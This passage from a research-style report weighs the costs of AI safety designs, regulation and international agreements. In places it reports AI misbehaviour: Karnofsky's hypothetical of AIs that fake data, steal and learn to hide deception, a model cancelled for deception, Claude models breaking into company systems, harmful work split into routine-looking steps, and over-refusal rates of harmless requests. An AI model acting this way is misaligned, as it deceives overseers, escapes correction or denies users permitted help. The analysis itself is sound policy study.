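With two weights, *s* = (−0.5, 1) and *r* = (1, 0), this gives *s*′ = (0, 1). The step no longer works against reasoning but keeps the rest of the safety improvement. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the best directions change as the weights change.

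*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method that protects several abilities at once. This version raised the average gain from safety training from 34% to 43% on one model and from 20% to 33% on another. But this average combines safety with general ability, so it doesn't measure the tax.

The most encouraging results come from *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combined the adjustment with reinforcement learning on safety and on ordinary reasoning problems.

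| Model size (parameters) | General ability, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% → 47.4% | 31% → 83% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% → 64.8% | 44% → 93% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% → 73.8% | 66% → 94% |

On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, a general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. These changes are close to zero, and the slight gains don't show that making a model safer makes it more useful, because the trained models also had extra practice at mathematics and programming. A rival could give an unsafe model the same practice.

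Some of the loss in usefulness had also shifted to unnecessary refusals, which ability tests don't measure. A safety-trained model refused 48% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 5% for the original. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%. The requests were deliberately misleading, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals, but people in medicine or security might see many.

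### Costs that fall unevenly across languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured the loss of usefulness in English and five other languages. They took four open-weight models, made a copy of each with its tendency to refuse removed, and gave both versions harmless questions on sensitive subjects. An AI judge picked the more helpful answer. The cost of safety in language *L* is the share of comparisons that the altered copy won, and the extra cost of using that language is

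extra cost(L) = cost(L) − cost(English)

For three of the four models, safety training reduced usefulness more in most of the other languages. Many users of those languages also got weaker protection against harmful answers. Refusals explained most of the loss in usefulness on the hardest questions. On easier questions, the safety-trained models usually answered but gave less practical detail, so counting refusals would not measure this loss.

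The fourth model, Qwen3, seemed to lose less usefulness for non-English users, but only because its safety training often failed to take effect in their languages. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by training two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety examples for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. The judge preferred the copy without safety training 58% of the time in English, but only 42% of the time on average in four other languages.

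This is one of the few experiments that properly isolate the effect of safety training, and on these questions the training made the AI less useful to English users. A developer that tests only in English could misjudge how much its safety training reduces usefulness in other markets.

### What customers can't see

Most of these results concern behaviour that a customer would notice, such as an insult, a dangerous instruction or a refusal. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier proposed tool AI, doubts that profits from fixing such behaviour will lead companies to fix more dangerous behaviour. His Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a hypothetical in which companies' early customer-service AIs give false information and offend people. The companies can't sell these products, so they train the AIs to stop, and some observers conclude that market incentives are enough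 to make AI safe.

Later AIs do research and manage money, and some fake their data while others steal. The companies again train against every incident they discover, and the number of incidents falls. But the AIs may have learned to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky compares them to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he was so good at hiding his drug use.

Suppose a model deceives its users 100 times in a million tasks, and the developer detects 90 of those cases. If training eliminates all 90, 10 remain. If it eliminates 45 and teaches the model to hide the other 45, 55 remain. The developer detects none in either case, so customers would pay the same for both models.

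One reader of AE Studio's post similarly objected that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. AE Studio replied that this was false of current models, which by default won't explain how to make anthrax, largely because of such training. Those refusals are a real benefit, but they address misuse rather than deception by the model itself.

The best reply to Karnofsky is that customers have more to lose from deception as they hand over more important work. A laboratory that relies on an agent's experiments will eventually find that some don't replicate, and it will pay for an agent it can trust. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception, which suggests that developers already take deception seriously before a launch. AE Studio adds that safety is most likely to survive further training if it also makes a model more capable, because each improvement then reinforces safety.

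This reply is convincing for deception that is discovered while the developer can still lose business over it, as Astra's was in OpenAI's tests. But a model that behaved well until nobody could correct it would pass the same tests, and much of the harm would fall on people who had never bought anything from its developer. Commercial pressure would prevent this only if the changes that made the product better also ruled out hidden deception. None of the experiments above measures whether they do, because they all score how a model behaves during testing.

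### Which safe designs claim a gain?

Bengio makes the boldest claim, that a Scientist AI would be more capable than a standard model, but no one has tested it. The gain claimed for guaranteed-safe AI comes from new markets, but ARIA dropped the trials most likely to demonstrate it. Advocates of AI that only advises mostly argue that the restriction sacrifices little, not that it makes the AI more useful.

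Researchers have measured gains in usefulness only for step-level reward models and MONA. The gains from step-level models came from using them to choose among finished solutions, which a developer can do while still training on results. MONA's gains were on tasks chosen because their rewards were flawed.

Interpretability tools could be very profitable for the companies that sell them, since developers could also use them to find ordinary bugs. But that wouldn't make up for the cost of training a readable model or for a long wait before every release.

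## Which safe designs do researchers judge too uncompetitive to be adopted?

Few of the proposed designs seem likely to pay for themselves, so a company would voluntarily adopt most of them only if it could afford the cost. AI that only gives advice is the one design for which there is something close to a general verdict that companies won't adopt it, and that verdict is based more on what companies sell than on what researchers have said. The main surveys of AI safety researchers don't ask what a design would cost the company that used it. Much of the criticism of Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI is that they wouldn't work, rather than that they would be uncompetitive.

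### Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals

Hubinger rated each proposal in 2020 by reasoning from its description, and most of the ratings depend on something nobody knew at the time. Two of the proposals resemble non-agentic AI. In microscope AI, developers train a model only to make predictions. Researchers then study its internals to find out what it learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make better decisions. STEM AI is a model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, in the hope that leaving out information about people will make it harder for the model to deceive them.

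Other proposals involve myopic training or interpretability. In amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers then train a better model either to imitate the assisted person or to win that person's approval. Approval is a myopic objective because the model earns it separately for each answer. Several proposals also include checks of the model's internals.

| Proposal | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
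|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | Predictors look cheap to train, but the cost of extracting their knowledge is unknown | "Biggest question mark": may suffice for a few large decisions, but not for many small ones |
| STEM AI | Depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language | Very narrow, but could still bring huge economic gains |
| Amplification by approval | Probably efficient, because judging work is easier than doing it | Could go beyond human ideas, or learn to sound convincing |
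| Amplification by imitation, with checks | Good for intellectual work, but fails if models rarely pass the checks | Depends on whether people can split every hard task into easier ones |
| Reinforcement learning, with checks | Expensive, unless every powerful AI needs it | Depends on whether the training environment can teach every job customers want done |

Hubinger thought short-sighted training, which relies on approval of single steps, might not teach a model long-term strategies or how to work out which early step deserved credit for a later success. A related proposal that counts later rewards could teach both. But Hubinger also thought a model that optimized for later steps might simplify its answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict, which would make the answers less useful. A short-sighted model would have no incentive to do this.

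The checks could be a problem if ordinary training doesn't produce models transparent enough to pass them. Training a model directly to pass would help, but it might also teach the model to hide what the checks are meant to detect.

Later events support both doubts about microscope AI. OpenAI's autoencoder missed much of the information in GPT-4, so extracting a model's knowledge is hard. Developers and customers have also adopted agents. Hubinger's exception for large decisions may still hold, because very little of what OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning.

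The prospects for STEM AI look worse than they did in 2020. General models such as Claude now help prove major theorems, so a model confined to science would have to compete with them there. Hubinger was probably also too hopeful about imitation, at least in mathematics, where DeepSeek's R1-Zero did much better by learning from results. The ratings of myopic training and the checks are still untested on a frontier product.

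Readers of the blog version of Hubinger's paper raised other objections. One thought that useful science requires a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either learn about people or be bad at science. Another questioned the distinction between the two kinds of competitiveness, arguing that if more training always improved performance, a poor system would just be one that hadn't trained for long enough. The reply was that most training methods eventually level off. Compute-equivalent costs have a similar limit, because extra compute can't enable an adviser to carry out its own advice.

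### What surveys have asked

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed survey of research priorities in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated how much they agreed with two statements about an area on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. The second, on tractability, was that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

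The ranking multiplies the two averages and covers the 76 areas with enough answers.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 | 7–8 |
| Changing pretraining to make models more interpretable | 4.00 | 3.80 | 27 | 5 |
| Adversarial training, including process supervision | 3.80 | 3.60 | 42 | 5 |
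| Verifiable architectures, including guaranteed-safe AI | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 | 11 |
| Finding features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 | 6–7 |

These ratings provide almost no information about competitiveness. Respondents judged the importance statement on the assumption that somebody had put the solution into practice, so they could strongly agree with the statement while believing that no company would adopt the solution. A low tractability score means that respondents expected $10 million of research funding to achieve little. Myopic training wasn't on the list of solutions.

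The survey's respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, the category that includes guaranteed-safe AI and a forerunner of Scientist AI. The standard deviation of its tractability ratings was 1.7 points on a scale four points wide, so several people must have answered near each end. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written relevant papers and encouraged respondents to rate only what they knew. The split is therefore probably among specialists, although twelve people are too few to represent a field.

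A larger survey found a similar order of preference. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked roughly 125 alignment researchers, most of whom had responded to a post on LessWrong, how promising they found various directions. The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, which included provably safe architectures. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches. They suspect that interpretability is popular because it offers quick, measurable and prestigious results.

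The survey also gives a reason to distrust claims about what researchers widely believe, because respondents misjudged their colleagues' views. They mostly disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, but predicted that their colleagues would agree.

Smaller studies also don't show which safe designs researchers consider too uncompetitive to be adopted. In the 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people were most excited about interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance research. The interviews weren't a representative sample, according to a companion post, *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026) asked readers and a panel of 15 researchers about interpretability, but the question was whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide from the tools,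 not whether companies can afford to use them.

### What the critics object to

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, counts five outputs that year on guaranteed-safe AI and two on Scientist AI, compared with 44 on sparse autoencoders and related methods. These counts show where researchers spend their time, but small interpretability experiments are also much easier to publish than a working Scientist AI.

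The review's lists of critics need checking. Its entry on AE Studio's search for negative alignment taxes cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". AE Studio commented that no such article seemed to exist and that the link was a placeholder, apparently written by a language model. The reviewers had spent only about two hours on each entry.

Critics of the more ambitious designs mostly doubt that they would work. A rich company can absorb high costs, but spending more doesn't necessarily fix a method that fails. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought that by the time AI was capable enough to carry out most of that plan, the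 plan would no longer matter, though its work on software security might be worth keeping. The nearest thing to an objection about competitiveness is the unanswered question of what share of valuable work the approach could cover.

### What companies choose to pay for

Companies' spending shows what they think they can afford, but not why they rejected the alternatives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly add input and output filters and other monitors around a safety-trained model. Attackers still get through at a high rate. The model can still work as an agent, so adding these layers sacrifices much less competitiveness than replacing it with an adviser would.

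The three leading laboratories fit this pattern. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists teams at Google DeepMind for interpretability, for overseeing advanced systems and for automating alignment research, and the company has published its plan as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI in 2025, but OpenAI has since described a series of reviews and monitors for its models. Anthropic has built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 that each try to correct one measurable failure, such as deception. It wants to speed up steps such as checking that a correction doesn't erode the model's general ability, which means it is looking for fixes with a low alignment tax.

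DeepSeek's decision to drop step rewards is stronger evidence because the company had tried them, whereas no leading company has reported building a full-scale Scientist AI and finding it too expensive.

Demand for agents also depends on their safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as widely deployed but says that their risks deter adoption, and it calls their safety and security a key bottleneck. This strengthens the case for selling a guardrail alongside an agent, one use of non-agentic AI that Bengio (2025) proposed in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. It gives less support to selling an adviser in place of an agent. In the abstract of a later talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio names the commercial value of automating human tasks as one reason that agents are advancing so quickly.

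### Who gains from each answer

Many of those who estimate how competitive safe designs would be have a stake in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents, so they benefit if AIs that only give advice can't compete. LawZero raises money on the prospect that a Scientist AI will cost no more than an ordinary model, and AE Studio sells alignment work that it says can pay for itself.

When researchers concede a weakness in an approach they favour, their opinion therefore deserves more weight than others. The table below includes four such concessions, from Ought, Ammann, the MONA researchers, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues.

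| Design | Main judgement | Who holds it | Who disagrees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that only advises | Too costly where customers want work done quickly | Branwen, and companies through what they sell | Drexler, for long-term decisions | Argument, plus usage data that doesn't isolate the value of acting |
| Scientist AI | May not work, or may arrive too late | *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*; Wiblin raised the problem of timing | Bengio, who expects a similar cost and greater capability | Argument |
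| Refusing to train on results | Too costly where programs can check the answers | Ought expected a loss, and DeepSeek found step rewards not worth the computation | Ought, for long-range forecasting | Experiments on step rewards, but only argument about the strict version |
| Myopic training | Loses good strategies that an overseer wouldn't approve in advance | Farquhar and colleagues; Hubinger had related doubts | Farquhar and colleagues think the loss worthwhile in sufficiently superhuman systems | Argument, plus small experiments on tasks with flawed rewards |
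| Guaranteed-safe AI | Won't work for general assistants | Hatfield-Dodds, and Ammann in the case of chatbots | Dalrymple and colleagues, who think it could plausibly be competitive | Argument |
| Models built to be readable | Too costly to sell | Gao, Rajaram and colleagues | No clear opponent, though the same researchers hope to narrow the gap | Measurement on small models |
| Interpretability checks before release | Too immature to require by law in 2025 | Amodei | No clear opponent, though Amodei expects a reliable scan by 2035 | Argument, plus delays that companies accepted for other reasons |

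## Could an uncompetitive safe design be adopted through regulation or agreement?

A company that won't adopt a safe design alone might adopt one if its rivals had to as well. Governments could penalise unsafe designs, subsidise safe ones or enforce an agreement between developers. Any of these measures would have to outweigh everything a company would gain by dropping the safe design, which can be more than the alignment tax. By December 2026, several governments were discussing common principles for AI, but no law in force appeared to require any of the designs.

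### Why both companies drop the safe design

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100 a year (the numbers are invented). The safe design costs its user 10 a year. If only one company uses it, the other takes 70 of the 100 instead of 50 because its product is better. Each company that uses the unsafe design also adds to the risk of a disaster, at an expected cost of 15 a year to each of the two companies. The table lists A's profit first.

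| | B uses the safe design | B uses the unsafe design |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the safe design | 40, 40 | 5, 55 |
| A uses the unsafe design | 55, 5 | 20, 20 |

Both companies would rather earn 40 than 20. But each earns 15 more with the unsafe design whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn 20. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that prisoner's dilemmas like this one lead companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

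The gain from dropping the safe design is

c + m − d = 10 + 20 − 15 = 15

where *c* is the alignment tax, *m* is the revenue the company takes from its rival, and *d* is the expected damage it does to itself by adding to the risk.

The companies want an agreement only if they believe the risk is substantial. In this example, two unsafe companies earn 50 − 2*d* each, so they would rather both be safe only if *d* is above 5. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with a similar condition. Two players who always choose the safe option earn 59 each, and two who always choose the unsafe one earn 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of losing everything, so they are better off being safe only if *p* is above 13%.

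### How large a penalty has to be

If the regulator catches every violation, a fine has to exceed 15, or 1.5 times the alignment tax of 10, to deter companies from switching to the unsafe design. If it catches half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 30. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 150, more than twice the cheating company's annual revenue. A subsidy for the safe design would also have to exceed 15, because a company reimbursed only for the alignment tax would still gain 5 by switching.

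Liability makes a company pay only after it has done harm. Suppose *d* comes from a 5% yearly chance of a disaster that costs each company 300. For liability to add 15 to a company's expected yearly cost, the company would have to owe another 300 in damages after a disaster. That is more than seven years of profit at 40 a year, and the company might already be bankrupt from the first loss of 300.

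*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) proposes that developers place a deposit with an independent custodian. A developer that deployed an AI without independent safety certification would forfeit the deposit, even if no harm followed.

In Tan's model, two rivals race to deploy a powerful AI and the winner takes the whole prize. Each assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. The disaster therefore costs a company the same whether it leads or follows, so its size has no effect on the decision. A company deploys once the prize exceeds

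(I + (1 − π) × L) / π

where *I* is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that the AI is safe, and *L* is the liability if it isn't. Suppose *I* is 10, π is 80%, and a disaster would cost each company 100. With no liability, a company deploys for any prize above 12.5. Someone who counted both companies' losses would wait for a prize of 62.5. To raise the company's threshold that far, *L* has to be 200, twice the damage to one company.

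Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers the method most useful for disasters that society would survive. The formula may overstate the deposit needed, because it assumes the developer loses the money only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If developers always lost the deposit for deploying without certification, a deposit of 40 would be enough in this example. Another option is to guarantee the loser 40% of the prize, which would have the same effect as the liability of 200.

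Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about the effect of a shared danger. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high they hold back without government intervention, because the leading firm reduces the danger to itself by slowing down. This is the main difference from Tan's model, where waiting doesn't make anyone safer.

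The risk may have to be very high. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do at least as well by keeping pace with safety research as by racing only if the yearly hazard of disaster is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here α − β is the growth rate of both firms' profits when they race, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the hazard has to be at least 10% a year. In an intermediate range, both firms might race or both might hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. An agreement could help there, even without a fine, by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to hold back.

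### How quickly someone has to notice cheating

Companies can also enforce an agreement by threatening to abandon it. In the two-company example, a cheat earns 55 a year instead of 40 until its rival notices. The rival then drops the safe design too, and both earn 20 from then on. If a company values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, cheating for *t* years doesn't pay as long as

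δ^t > 15/35

A company that values next year's profit at 80% of this year's would keep to the agreement if its rival would notice cheating within 3.8 years. If it values next year's profit at 50%, the limit is about 15 months. Both limits would be shorter if cheating brought a lasting lead, and if the lead were decisive, no detection would be fast enough to deter cheating.

Verification therefore has to cover models that companies haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. According to Tan, a company that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if inspections show that its rival is about to win. Sharing the prize would reduce this temptation by making losing less serious.

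### Making compute more expensive

A government might try to slow the race by taxing compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied whether this would make AI safer. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

*X_p* and *X_s* are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, and *s* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. *A* and *B* are constants, and α and β determine how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder an AI becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

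When the developers are identical, making compute more expensive reduces the risk of disaster if and only if

θ > α / β

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *k*, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of k^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds start at 9 to 1 (a 90% chance of safety), and a price rise halves both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds improve to 12.7 to 1, or 92.7%. If θ is 0.5, they fall to 7.6 to 1, or 88.3%, because cutting safety work lowers the odds more than building a weaker AI raises them.

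A tax on compute is therefore more promising if safety gets much harder as AI improves. Models' written reasoning is revealing less, which is one sign that this might happen. A tax could backfire for products such as self-driving cars, where customers already insist on safety. Jensen and colleagues chose values of θ to illustrate the result and didn't measure θ for real AI systems.

They also considered subsidising compute for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by making the race closer. Even subsidising a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rival can increase the risk, since the rival may take less care over safety to catch up. Jensen concludes in a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety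 tax*, that changing prices alone isn't especially promising and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### Limiting autonomous AI and permitting tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a law that would directly favour AI that only advises. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would face the strictest liability, which in some cases would include personal criminal liability. A system that lacked at least one of these properties would qualify for ordinary liability, under which a victim has to show that the developer was at fault. A powerful adviser could qualify because it isn't autonomous. Courts could also order a developer to stop clearly dangerous work.

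Aguirre would add legal caps on the compute used to train and run AI, enforced through the chips. A chip's response time can show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. Manufacturers could also limit which other chips a chip can connect to, or make it stop working unless its owner regularly obtains new permission. Chips could sign a record of the code, data and compute that went into a model. These measures would be easier to enforce because only a few large companies make the relevant hardware.

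These checks measure computation, not the autonomy that liability depends on. Aguirre would protect general systems "largely incapable of independent action", but a capable adviser might not qualify if a customer can turn it into an agent with a short program. The law would need to specify whether the developer or the customer is liable for what the agent does. Aguirre also warns that better algorithms could make a fixed compute cap obsolete.

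### Halting superintelligence by treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until people can build superintelligence safely. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt might last decades, though people could keep using existing AI and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

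The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption and intelligence work. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves.

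The coalition would also have to restrict research, because research reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this compute falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years (ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2) and would no longer be monitored. If the compute fell tenfold a year, this would take two years. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and they acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers.

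The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would stop unsafe rivals from pulling ahead while researchers spent years developing a safe design, though it wouldn't change any design's alignment tax. It would have to include nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

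### Bengio's coalition of states

Bengio proposes that a group of perhaps ten governments develop safe AI together, possibly with companies, and share control of it. The group would start with democracies and could eventually include the whole world. Because its members would be paying for a public good, the AI wouldn't have to earn back its alignment tax in the market. Bengio hopes that a different design could let the group overtake the leading companies, and that reliable AI would give middle-sized countries something to bargain with.

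Wiblin objected that the members might oppress everyone else, one of them might seize control, or their leaders might use the AI against their own citizens. Bengio replied that the founding agreement would have to set out a clear mission, and that one bad government would find it harder to take over if ten shared the decisions. Members would need to check that nobody was running a secret rival project or taking over the shared one. Bengio thinks changes to software or chips could make these checks reliable, even between countries that distrust each other, but says there is too little research on them.

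The coalition's funding wouldn't stop companies outside it from selling unsafe AI, so the coalition would still have to produce something competitive or persuade its members to restrict the alternatives.

### Requiring evidence of safety without choosing a design

A government could instead require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A developer could then choose the most competitive design that met the standard. Bengio expects governments to find it easier to demand proof of safety that satisfies independent scientists once someone has demonstrated an AI that is both safe and competitive.

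Under a safety-case rule, reviewers would have to check the evidence and confirm that it describes the model the company uses. They would need access to the model and its training records, and a way to detect later changes. Such a rule is easier to write than one requiring a particular design, because legislators don't have to predict which research will succeed.

Regulators would have difficulty deciding what standard of safety to require. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. Requiring that assurance would amount to a ban on frontier AI, but if regulators accepted the evidence that companies already produce, companies would have little reason to change their designs.

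### Using the costly design only where the stakes are high

Developers would need less persuading if they had to use an expensive design for only a few tasks. If a share *f* of tasks costs *k* times as much as usual, the average cost rises by

f × (k − 1)

If 1% of tasks cost fifty times as much, the total cost rises by 0.01 × 49, or 49%. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than the 4,900% increase from using the design for everything. A regulator could, for example, require developers to use a specially vetted AI for decisions about how to train the next model, but not for ordinary office work.

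The main objection is that people may not recognise dangerous tasks beforehand. Suppose 100 of a million tasks are dangerous, and a sorting system sends 1% of all tasks to the costly design, including 80 of the dangerous ones. Even if the costly design never failed, it would prevent only 80% of the harm. If catching 95 of the dangerous tasks meant sending 10% of all tasks to the costly design, the average cost would rise by 490%.

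Some dangers depend on context that a sorting system doesn't have. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, their developer thought the models were doing security exercises. An AI with harmful goals could also split its work into steps that each look routine. The case for selective use is weakest for advice or research, where a harmful idea can appear in any conversation.

### Where governments stand

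Some of the calls for coordination come from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that major developers backed a similar call from Amodei in September, but that policymakers' reactions were mixed. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Other critics worry that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

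The UK has the most developed proposal for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its four guardrails are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

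The guardrails don't name a design or set a penalty. Independent checks could become a rule requiring safety cases, but for now Burnham is only asking companies to cooperate. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

The United States is a major obstacle to binding rules. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, according to Reuters, Trump had said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. The same concern about rivals makes companies drop a safe design. Trump's earlier remark suggests that he might accept some limits if China did too.

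Axios reported in September that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement mentioned it. Neither government has announced anything like the inspections that a halt would require.

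The European Union's AI Act, the best-known AI law in force, bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones and requires transparency for others. As Aguirre points out, it doesn't prevent companies from developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It also doesn't require them to build advisers instead of agents, stop training on results, prove mathematically that their systems are safe or inspect a model's internals before releasing it.
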